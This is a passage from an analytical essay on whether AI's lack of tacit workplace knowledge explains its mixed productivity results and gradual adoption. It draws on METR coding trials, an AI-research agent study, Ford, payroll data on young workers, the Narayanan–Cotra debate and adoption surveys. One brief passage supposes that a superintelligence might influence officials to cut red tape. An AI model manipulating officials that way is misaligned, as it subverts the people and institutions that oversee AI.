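One programmer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its changes in the wrong place. Another explained that a line of code had to stay to preserve compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, and that the model lacked this information. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, because the programmer was able to explain it to the researchers. But he also said such things were very hard to give the model. He would have to foresee which of the many facts he knew about the project it would need.

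The researchers had little evidence for this explanation beyond the remarks of the programmers, who had misjudged whether AI was saving them time. There is better evidence that familiarity mattered, since the slowdown was greater on kinds of task the programmers knew well. But that doesn't show that the AI lacked their knowledge, because even an AI that knew everything they did would have less time to save on a task that an expert can do quickly.

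The AI's mistakes are also hard to classify. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify its code. A model can waste a programmer's time because it lacks information about the project's history or because it is bad at programming, and the trial could not separate these causes.

### A second trial with better tools

Newer models provide a rough test of whether the projects' unwritten history was the main reason AI slowed the programmers down. The projects still had that history in 2025, so if it was the main reason, newer models should have slowed the programmers down too, unless they had found another way to learn the history or do without it.

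METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were starting to use agents that can independently search a project and edit its files. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

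METR thinks AI probably helped more than this. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Programmers probably kept back tasks of this kind.

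Some of the new recruits worked on smaller and less mature projects, which should have less unwritten history. If that history were the main obstacle, we might expect the recruits to have gained more than the ten returning programmers, but their estimated gain was smaller. This doesn't support the idea that unwritten knowledge was the main obstacle, though it isn't strong evidence because the margins of error are wide and the groups may have differed in other ways.

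The likely improvement since the first trial also has more than one possible explanation. One is that a better model writes better code from the same information, which would mean the earlier problem was ability. Another is that an agent may search the project and find the old discussion that explains the odd line, or run the tests and discover that removing the line breaks something. The agent would then have inferred the programmer's knowledge or done without it.

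Larger estimates of time saved often don't account for familiarity with the code. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By this measure, AI made the work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, which the researcher treats as a soft upper limit. An experienced engineer who had never seen the code would take longer than the programmers in the trials, who had worked on theirs for years, so a comparison with that engineer would make the time saved look larger.

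### How much context companies supply

If an AI lacks local knowledge that people can state, a firm can put that knowledge in the prompt. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, examined this in September 2025. For tasks that businesses send to Claude through their own software, it compared how much text they supplied with how much they got back.

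Across tasks, an input 1% longer went with an output about 0.38% longer, so a task with twice as much input had about 30% more output. Anthropic's researchers noted that complex tasks tend to need a lot of context, and suggested that the cost of gathering and organising it could hold some firms back even where the model is capable of the work. An insurer might have to modernise its records and question its staff before it could give Claude what the clerk knows about a broker.

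This interpretation is reasonable, but the figures are only weak evidence for it. Long answers are not necessarily good, and some tasks, such as translating a contract, need long inputs and outputs for reasons unrelated to local knowledge. The data also omit the firms that matter most to the argument, those that never sent a request because they could not assemble the context. The prompts contain only information that somebody has already made explicit.

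### Knowing when research is good enough

Some of the knowledge a task needs belongs to a profession rather than a firm. Researchers, for example, learn what counts as convincing evidence from supervisors, reviewers and colleagues, and much of this is collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could manage without such training. They gave the agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One concerned the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI use, separate computing power for experiments,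 and access to the web. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

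The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that none could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

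The agents were also bad at judging which criticisms mattered. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents treated serious and trivial faults much alike, adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the agents' own reviewer was still recommending rejection. Similarly, the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested on laboratory records often had the relevant fact but did not recognise its importance.

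A lack of tacit knowledge would explain some of this, but Kirgis and colleagues do not make that diagnosis. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become fixed on their first conclusions. Some failures had nothing to do with unwritten standards. The agents knew the conference's nine-page limit and exceeded it, and they ignored written instructions about how long to explore. The agents seem to have lost track of instructions over several days of work. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing could not simply say so.

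The test was small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views about how to answer the questions. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, so the problem was not limited to one model. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

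Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewers, which never accepted the agents' own final drafts, are one possible remedy. If such reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents to satisfy them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad would require giving them a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers and comparing their decisions with experts'.

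### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford's executives are more certain that a lack of experience caused their automated systems' poor results. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that the carmaker hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years to mentor younger workers and help it get more out of AI.

Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly expected AI, combined with Ford's design requirements, to produce high-quality cars. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Poon called AI a fantastic tool but "only as good as the information you use to train it".

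GoAuto reports that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" the 350 engineers. This is more careful than the many headlines that said Ford had rehired them, which suggest that it had dismissed 350 people and then changed its mind. The engineers now lead mandatory quality reviews, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, and Motor1 reports that they also help to reprogram the AI.

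These engineers may bring more than one kind of knowledge. An engineer who remembers that a bracket met every requirement and still cracked could type that fact into a database, and Ford's old warranty claims might contain it too. If she feels uneasy about a drawing without knowing why, the company needs her to look at its drawings, or at least needs a record of the ones that have made her uneasy. Hiring her helps in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show which kind of knowledge was missing.

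It is also unclear how much the engineers improved the cars. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* reports that Ford returned to the top of JD Power's Initial Quality Study, which it had last led in 2010. But Ford had made other changes too. According to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, the company used to take a whole engine apart for inspection about once every three months and now does so daily, using predictive software to help choose the engines. The mandatory reviews might also have caught more faults no matter who led them.

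### Fewer jobs for young workers

If experience gives people knowledge that AI lacks, employers who need fewer beginners should still want experienced staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in records from the American payroll company ADP, using a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

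Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Young people now leave exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, so the gap comes from employers hiring fewer of them.

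The economists suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and make tacit knowledge more valuable. They tested this by scoring each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score reflects the formal education a job requires and its use of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score reflects required experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with higher tacit scores.

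The first of these relationships is no longer statistically significant once the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the second remains. The tacit score is also a crude measure. A job that requires ten years' experience may also require a licence, a list of clients or the authority to sign contracts, and any of these could protect the person who has it. Nor does the result show that AI is why experienced people in these jobs did well.

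The call-centre study seems to show the opposite, because the tool gave novices some of the benefits of experience and did little for experts. If AI did this everywhere, experience would become less valuable. Both results could be right if the value of experience depends on how much of it appears in work records. A support agent's chats record her skill largely in full, while a sales manager's skill may lie in meetings that nobody recorded. It also matters whether the tool advises a novice or does her job. A 30% improvement makes her more useful, but an employer that can automate most of her tasks may not hire her.

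Some evidence suggests that this second difference matters. The economists used the Economic Index's classification of conversations with Claude to distinguish jobs in which people mainly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mainly work with it. Employment of young workers declined in jobs where handing tasks over was common. Among people over 40, employment grew slightly faster in jobs where people mainly worked with AI.

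### Other explanations for the gap

The young workers' gap began to open soon after interest rates rose and while many offices were still adjusting to remote work. Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates. The latest version compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusts for several factors like these.

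| What the economists adjusted for | Employment growth of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 |
| Remote work offered in job adverts | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, job adverts and share of graduates together | −8.0 |

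Interest rates make almost no difference here, and remote work makes little. The economists Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payroll records, found that remote work explains much more of the relationship between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the proportion of new hires who were young. The disagreement may therefore come from differences in the data.

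Remote work could also make beginners less attractive to employers, even without AI, because they may pick up less tacit knowledge from colleagues they rarely sit beside. If so, evidence that remote work caused part of the gap would weaken the case that AI caused it, but not the case that tacit knowledge is important.

Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all the adjustments together, the remaining gap is not clearly distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, adjusting for graduates correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

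The jobs most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the earlier gain. The remaining 17 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and are harder to explain as a return to normal. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms.

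### Telling missing knowledge from other causes

These studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of AI. METR's first trial randomly assigned AI to tasks, so the main other explanations for the slowdown are chance and a few flaws in the design. The call-centre study did not randomly assign the tool to most agents, but it could compare the same agents before and after they got it. The payroll study measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, not whether a particular employer uses it, so anything else that affected the same occupations after 2022 might produce the same pattern.

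Random assignment does not reveal why AI helped or hindered, because the programmers got the whole tool at once, with its ability, its errors and its ignorance of their project. To isolate the ignorance, a researcher would have to vary what the AI knows and keep everything else the same. An insurer could do this with claims that the clerk finds doubtful, by randomly assigning each to one of four systems:

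- a model that has only the files;
- the same model with notes from a long interview with the clerk;
- the same model after fine-tuning on her past decisions;
- a more capable model that has only the files.

If the interview notes helped most, the missing knowledge was something the clerk could put into words. If fine-tuning helped and the notes did not, the model was probably learning something from her decisions that the interview did not draw out. If the more capable model improved the results on its own, the files already contained what the first model needed. If nothing helped, the cue might be missing from all the records, as it would be if she were listening for hesitation on the telephone.

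The insurer would need a measure of success other than agreement with the clerk, such as whether later evidence showed a claim was false, and hundreds of doubtful claims for each system. Participants could also skew the results, as often happens in workplace studies. METR's programmers kept back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, and a clerk who feared for her job might leave her best methods out of the interview. The notes would then seem useless even though she could have explained what the model was missing.

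## What the evidence implies for the pace of AI adoption

An insurer could learn from such an experiment what its own AI lacks. Forecasters have to guess what future AI systems will lack across a whole economy. They disagree about how quickly AI will spread partly because they disagree about where a machine can learn to do a job.

### Learning inside real organisations

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and computers did. Narayanan explained how learning comes into this in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The magazine Asterisk published it as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). His reasoning has four steps:

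1. Jobs such as booking travel are full of unusual cases that a system has to learn to handle.
2. It often has to learn them by doing real tasks in real organisations.
3. This takes time, because the data arrive only as fast as the work does, and few people want to be test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes.
4. The outside world therefore limits how fast AI spreads. It also limits how fast AI improves, because developers learn from one product in use how to build a better one.

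In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

The essay's main example is the self-driving car. Its developers let the system act, collected the data, improved the system and repeated, much as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. AlphaZero needed a few hours, whereas the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the essay's critics at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes the passage.

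There is good evidence that jobs depend on knowledge a new system lacks, such as what Bridgewater counts as interesting news or the reason for an odd line in an old program. It is less clear that a system has to do the job to learn this. Bridgewater's model learned from labelled documents and the call-centre tool from old chats, so neither had to practise on customers first. Practice matters more when the records leave out the cues that workers rely on, or when a system trained to copy people fails once it acts for itself, as Waymo's early imitation of human drivers did.

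Organisations let AI in more slowly where a mistake would do more harm. Narayanan makes this point when he says he finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a report doesn't commit anyone to a costly action. By the same reasoning, an insurer might let AI draft letters for a clerk to check long before it lets AI reject a claim.

### Practice that carries over

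Cotra questions whether so much of the learning has to happen on the job. AI companies can collect data cheaply from games, simulations and their own internal work. If a system learned how to learn by training on this data, it might need only a few examples of each new job. As an illustration, she suggests that 10 million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples a system needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

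Cotra thinks current AI systems are still worse than people at two general skills, noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data. If they caught up, companies might not have to make AI reliable one job at a time. But she would prefer AI to need a lot of data for every job, because its harms would then appear first in smaller forms that people could respond to.

A reduction on that scale would make a great difference to a profession in which thousands of firms do similar work, but it might not be enough for local knowledge. A clerk who settles 2,000 claims a year would need five years to produce 10,000 examples, and some of the brokers would have changed by then. Someone would also still have to provide the plumbers' invoices.

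### What would change their minds

Cotra proposed several results that might count against Narayanan's view, and he agreed that they would:

- training on games that carries over to much more open-ended tasks;
- an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell;
- a general personal assistant, available by 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it;
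- evidence from inside AI companies that staff were letting AI lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums of money.

Narayanan added that convincing simulations would also count against it. In his view, the strongest evidence would be AI developing, mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

Cotra hoped that tests like these would separate the two views, but she named no result that would make her give up hers. She had looked for a good measure of learning from few examples but hadn't found one, because it is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know what it seems to be learning. Cotra and Narayanan discussed giving a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. They agreed that the result would be convincing only if the model became fluent, which the existing test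 did not require.

Later results partly support each of them. In 2026, Generalist AI reported that its robots needed only about an hour of data for each new task. This fits Cotra's idea of a lot of general practice followed by a few examples. But the company had collected much of its data in real homes and workplaces, so the robots don't meet Narayanan's condition of a skill developed mostly in a laboratory. Waymo's cars don't meet it either, since they depend on human driving records and city maps.

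Research is a harder test of transfer. A machine can easily practise programming. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues could program well enough to run hundreds of experiments, but they could not tell when their evidence was good enough for a paper. This supports Narayanan's view, though the test was small and later models may do better.

The evidence about personal assistants is only indirect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. This doesn't suggest that many had handed over their email and travel, although a really good assistant would take up little of its owner's time. As for AI companies, Anthropic has published measurements of what its models contribute to its research.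 Cotra and Narayanan both wanted this kind of openness, but the company made the measurements itself.

### If AI improves itself

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. Each generation of AI would help build a better one, until today's list of things AI can't do no longer applied. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit depends on how much data a system needs in order to learn, and that amount can fall. The group points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years.

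The example shows that much faster learning is possible. But it also supports Cotra's point that earlier experience can replace practice at the job, because a teenager has spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do before her first lesson. However few examples a system needs, they must contain the cue, and self-improvement in a data centre cannot supply it.

The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users, rather than cautious organisations, will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had described a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In reply, the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without official approval.

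Both examples may be typical of their kind, because the two tools depend on local knowledge in different ways. The sepsis tool had to work from the hospital's records, even where they were incomplete. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has examined the patient herself, so she can supply what the chatbot lacks and ignore advice that doesn't fit. AI can therefore spread very quickly as an adviser without learning anyone's unwritten knowledge, but this reasoning doesn't extend to replacing the doctor, who supplies that knowledge.

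The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the adopters that matter most, so its forecast doesn't depend on insurers or hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and their staff are already expert users, so local practice should delay them less than almost anyone else. A superintelligence built at one of these companies might help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing in a passage quoted in Henry Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* that better technical design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI.

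Cotra observed that she was asking where the first dramatic effects would appear, while Narayanan was describing how long change takes to reach everyone. Tacit knowledge in ordinary workplaces matters much more to his question than to hers, since slow adoption by insurers would not show that a laboratory cannot automate its own research.

### How much time could faster learning save?

Even instant learning would save only the time that an organisation now spends on learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer takes 36 months to put AI in charge of its routine claims. It spends 12 of these months discovering how its staff really work and teaching this to the system. It spends the other 24 on contracts, new software, legal checks and retraining. A superintelligence that learned local practice instantly would reduce the total to 24 months, so adoption would be 1.5 times as fast.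 If learning took 30 of the 36 months, the total would fall to six months, and adoption would be six times as fast.

If adoption takes *T* months, *L* of them spent learning, and the steps happen one after another, instant learning makes adoption *T* ÷ (*T* − *L*) times as fast. The next table uses the same invented insurer.

| Change | If learning takes 12 of the 36 months | If learning takes 30 of the 36 months |
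|---|---|---|
| Learning is ten times as fast | 25.2 months (1.4 times as fast) | 9 months (4 times as fast) |
| Learning is instant | 24 months (1.5 times as fast) | 6 months (6 times as fast) |
| Learning is instant and everything else takes half the time | 12 months (3 times as fast) | 3 months (12 times as fast) |

When learning is a small part of the delay, a system that learns ten times as fast saves the insurer nearly as much time as one that learns instantly. To go much faster, the insurer would have to shorten the other steps too. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with these steps. AI could write the new software and draft the contracts, but it couldn't make a regulator answer sooner unless the regulator agreed to work differently.

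Faster learning saves less time if other steps overlap with it. If ten months of legal checks take place during the 12 months of learning, the whole project takes 26 months. Instant learning would then save only two months, because the legal checks would still take ten.

Later insurers might also have less to learn than the first. If nine of the 12 months are spent learning practices common to the whole trade, a software company could teach a system these once and sell it to other insurers. The next insurer would need only three months to teach the system about its own brokers and plumbers, and would finish in 27 months overall. So even if Narayanan is right that AI must learn inside real organisations, most of the resulting delay may fall on the first few customers in each trade.

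None of the workplace studies measured how much of the delay comes from learning local practice. A forecaster who guesses a third will therefore disagree with one who guesses five-sixths about the effect of superintelligence, even if they agree about everything it can do.

### Organisations that change in response

The calculation assumes that a system can finish learning local practice, which Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give reasons to doubt in *AI as Social Technology*. They compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. Every summary leaves something out, and people change their behaviour once others rely on that summary.

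One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers and stored the crop, could mix good grain with poor until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade. The farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

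Something similar could happen at the insurer. If AI scores each claim for signs of fraud, brokers will soon learn what a high-scoring claim looks like and coach their clients to avoid writing one. What the system learned from the clerk about honest descriptions of a burst pipe would then go out of date, partly because the insurer had used it. The insurer would have to keep repeating some of the 12 months of learning.

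Farrell and Shalizi also argue that much of an organisation's work is choosing between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency, had to balance reviving the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. An insurer has to balance kindness to widowers against the risk of fraud. Staff at every level make such choices and adjust to the choices of others, so replacing them with a system that carries out orders from above would remove part of how the organisation chooses its aims.

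This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence could read an insurer's files and discover the correct way to run it, but a weaker argument about the speed of adoption. The clerk doesn't have a correct balance between kindness and suspicion either, and a system that settled such cases about as acceptably as she does might satisfy her employer. The two writers are also mainly discussing today's language models and their near successors. They don't claim that adoption will be slow, and they doubt that anyone can predict it confidently.

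### Who would control the knowledge

The speed of adoption also depends on who gains from it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that if AI can turn local knowledge into data, control may shift from the people who held that knowledge to central owners.

In the model, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and no contract can specify this effort in advance. The three parties then bargain over what they have earned. Each receives the amount it would add by joining the others, averaged over all the orders in which the three could join.

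A manager arrives before headquarters half the time. When she does, she can earn something by herself if she owns her café, but nothing if headquarters owns it. Ownership therefore gives her a reason to learn about her customers. As long as nobody can extract her knowledge, a café is useless to headquarters without her, and the chain earns more if the managers own the cafés. This theorem formalizes Hayek's case for the man on the spot.

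The result can change once AI makes the knowledge transferable. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. Let α be the value of that effort when she works alone with her own café, as a fraction of its value when headquarters helps her run it. The parts of her reward that depend on ownership are proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

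λ > 1 + 3α.

For instance, if she could get a fifth of the value on her own, running the cafés together would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can still be better below this threshold because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

In a second version of the model, headquarters can process information about only some of its cafés. With 100 cafés and the same α, central control would require λ to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters could handle half of them, but only about 1.2 if it could handle them all. AI would therefore favour central control both by making knowledge transferable and by helping headquarters use more of it.

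These results depend on several assumptions:

- AI has already made the local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with examples, such as the retailer Walmart's use of sales data, but the model doesn't derive it.
- The managers cannot make agreements with each other. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, joint bargaining was what protected workers' pay.
- Headquarters still needs the managers' effort and has to bargain for it. An AI that could do a manager's job would weaken her position further.
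- Running cafés together makes every manager's effort more valuable by the same factor.

The economists also describe opposing forces, including laws that require human oversight, rare situations with little data, and customers who prefer a human decision. They expect these to matter less as AI improves, but warn that the transition could be long and that local decisions may work better during upheaval.

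In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The managers' job was to carry out the plan. A central owner can thus take over some local decisions without advanced AI, using explicit rules and up-to-date sales figures, and without learning whatever the managers know but can't say.

The model contains no dates, so it can't predict how fast AI will be adopted, but it does suggest where people would help or resist. The owner of a chain has a reason to hurry, and the chain's tills already produce the records. In a law firm owned by its senior partners, the people who would lose control also decide whether to record their methods.

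### New firms built around AI

An incumbent's practices may not matter if a new firm takes its customers, because the new firm can design its business so that it does not need the incumbent's tacit knowledge. An insurer founded around AI has no old claims manual, and no staff who know which of its rules to ignore. It does not need to know that a certain broker never sends photographs, because it can sell directly to the public and refuse to process a claim without photographs.

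The new insurer still has to learn about the world outside its office. Its plumbers may overcharge too, and it has neither old invoices to compare nor years of past claims from which to set prices. It must also persuade a regulator to license it, investors to provide capital and customers to trust it with their homes. They don't have to decide faster just because its software is more intelligent.

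New firms also take time to grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new insurer starts with 1% of the market and doubles its share every year. It would need more than five and a half years to reach half the market. Existing firms might respond long before then, so new firms could speed up adoption even if few of them survived.

New firms built around AI should take business from older firms fastest where they need no licence, customers can switch easily and mistakes are cheap to correct, as with a small software product. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, but this doesn't show that those firms are built around it or are taking business from older ones.

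### What the adoption figures show

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes the share of American employers that used AI in the previous fortnight. It rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and then about AI in any business function, so figures from before then aren't comparable (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Since October 2026, following an executive order, it has called ordinary AI "Super Intelligence". The first two results with this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

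Other surveys give very different figures because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weights firms in the Census data by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payments recorded by the finance company Ramp.

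| What counts as adoption | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A US employer used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32%, November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| An individual in the US uses generative AI for work | 41%, November 2025 | Allen |
| A US business that uses Ramp paid for AI that month | 55.9%, September 2026 | Benaich |
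| An executive in one of four countries says the firm uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| A respondent to McKinsey says the organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 | Benaich |

The Census figure is the most representative of all American employers, although only about one in ten businesses contacted for the detailed survey replied. McKinsey's respondents are far less typical, because more than a third work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

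Businesses have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). The rate at the beginning of November was slightly higher.

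A firm can begin using AI without teaching it anything about the firm. A survey may count a firm as using AI even if an employee has only asked a chatbot to shorten an email. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks they still do themselves. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had attended the bank's training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

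We would expect this if AI were spreading as an adviser because it lacked the knowledge to take over, but also if it were unreliable, if the law required a person to decide, or if firms had not had time to reorganise. A report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarised in WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026), lists other obstacles, including limited finance, a shortage of specialised skills, uncertainty about the law and difficulty connecting AI to existing systems. Missing tacit knowledge could cause some of that difficulty, for instance if nobody remembers how an old database works, but the survey categories don't separate it from other technical problems.

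Comparing types of firm doesn't settle the question either. American firms use AI least in production, distribution and sourcing. This could be because bodily skill and personal contacts matter there, or because these functions need less text, which is mainly what language models produce. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Large firms probably have more scattered local knowledge than small ones, but they also have more money, technical staff and people who might try a chatbot, so their higher use of AI doesn't show that such knowledge is no obstacle.

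To find the cause of the delay, researchers would need to know how long firms take to get from a first trial to routine use, and what they spend the time on. They could compare insurers that bought the same software but differ in whether they record their telephone calls. If missing cues cause much of the delay, the insurers with recordings should reach routine use sooner. Even then, the researchers would have to check that those insurers weren't simply better organised.
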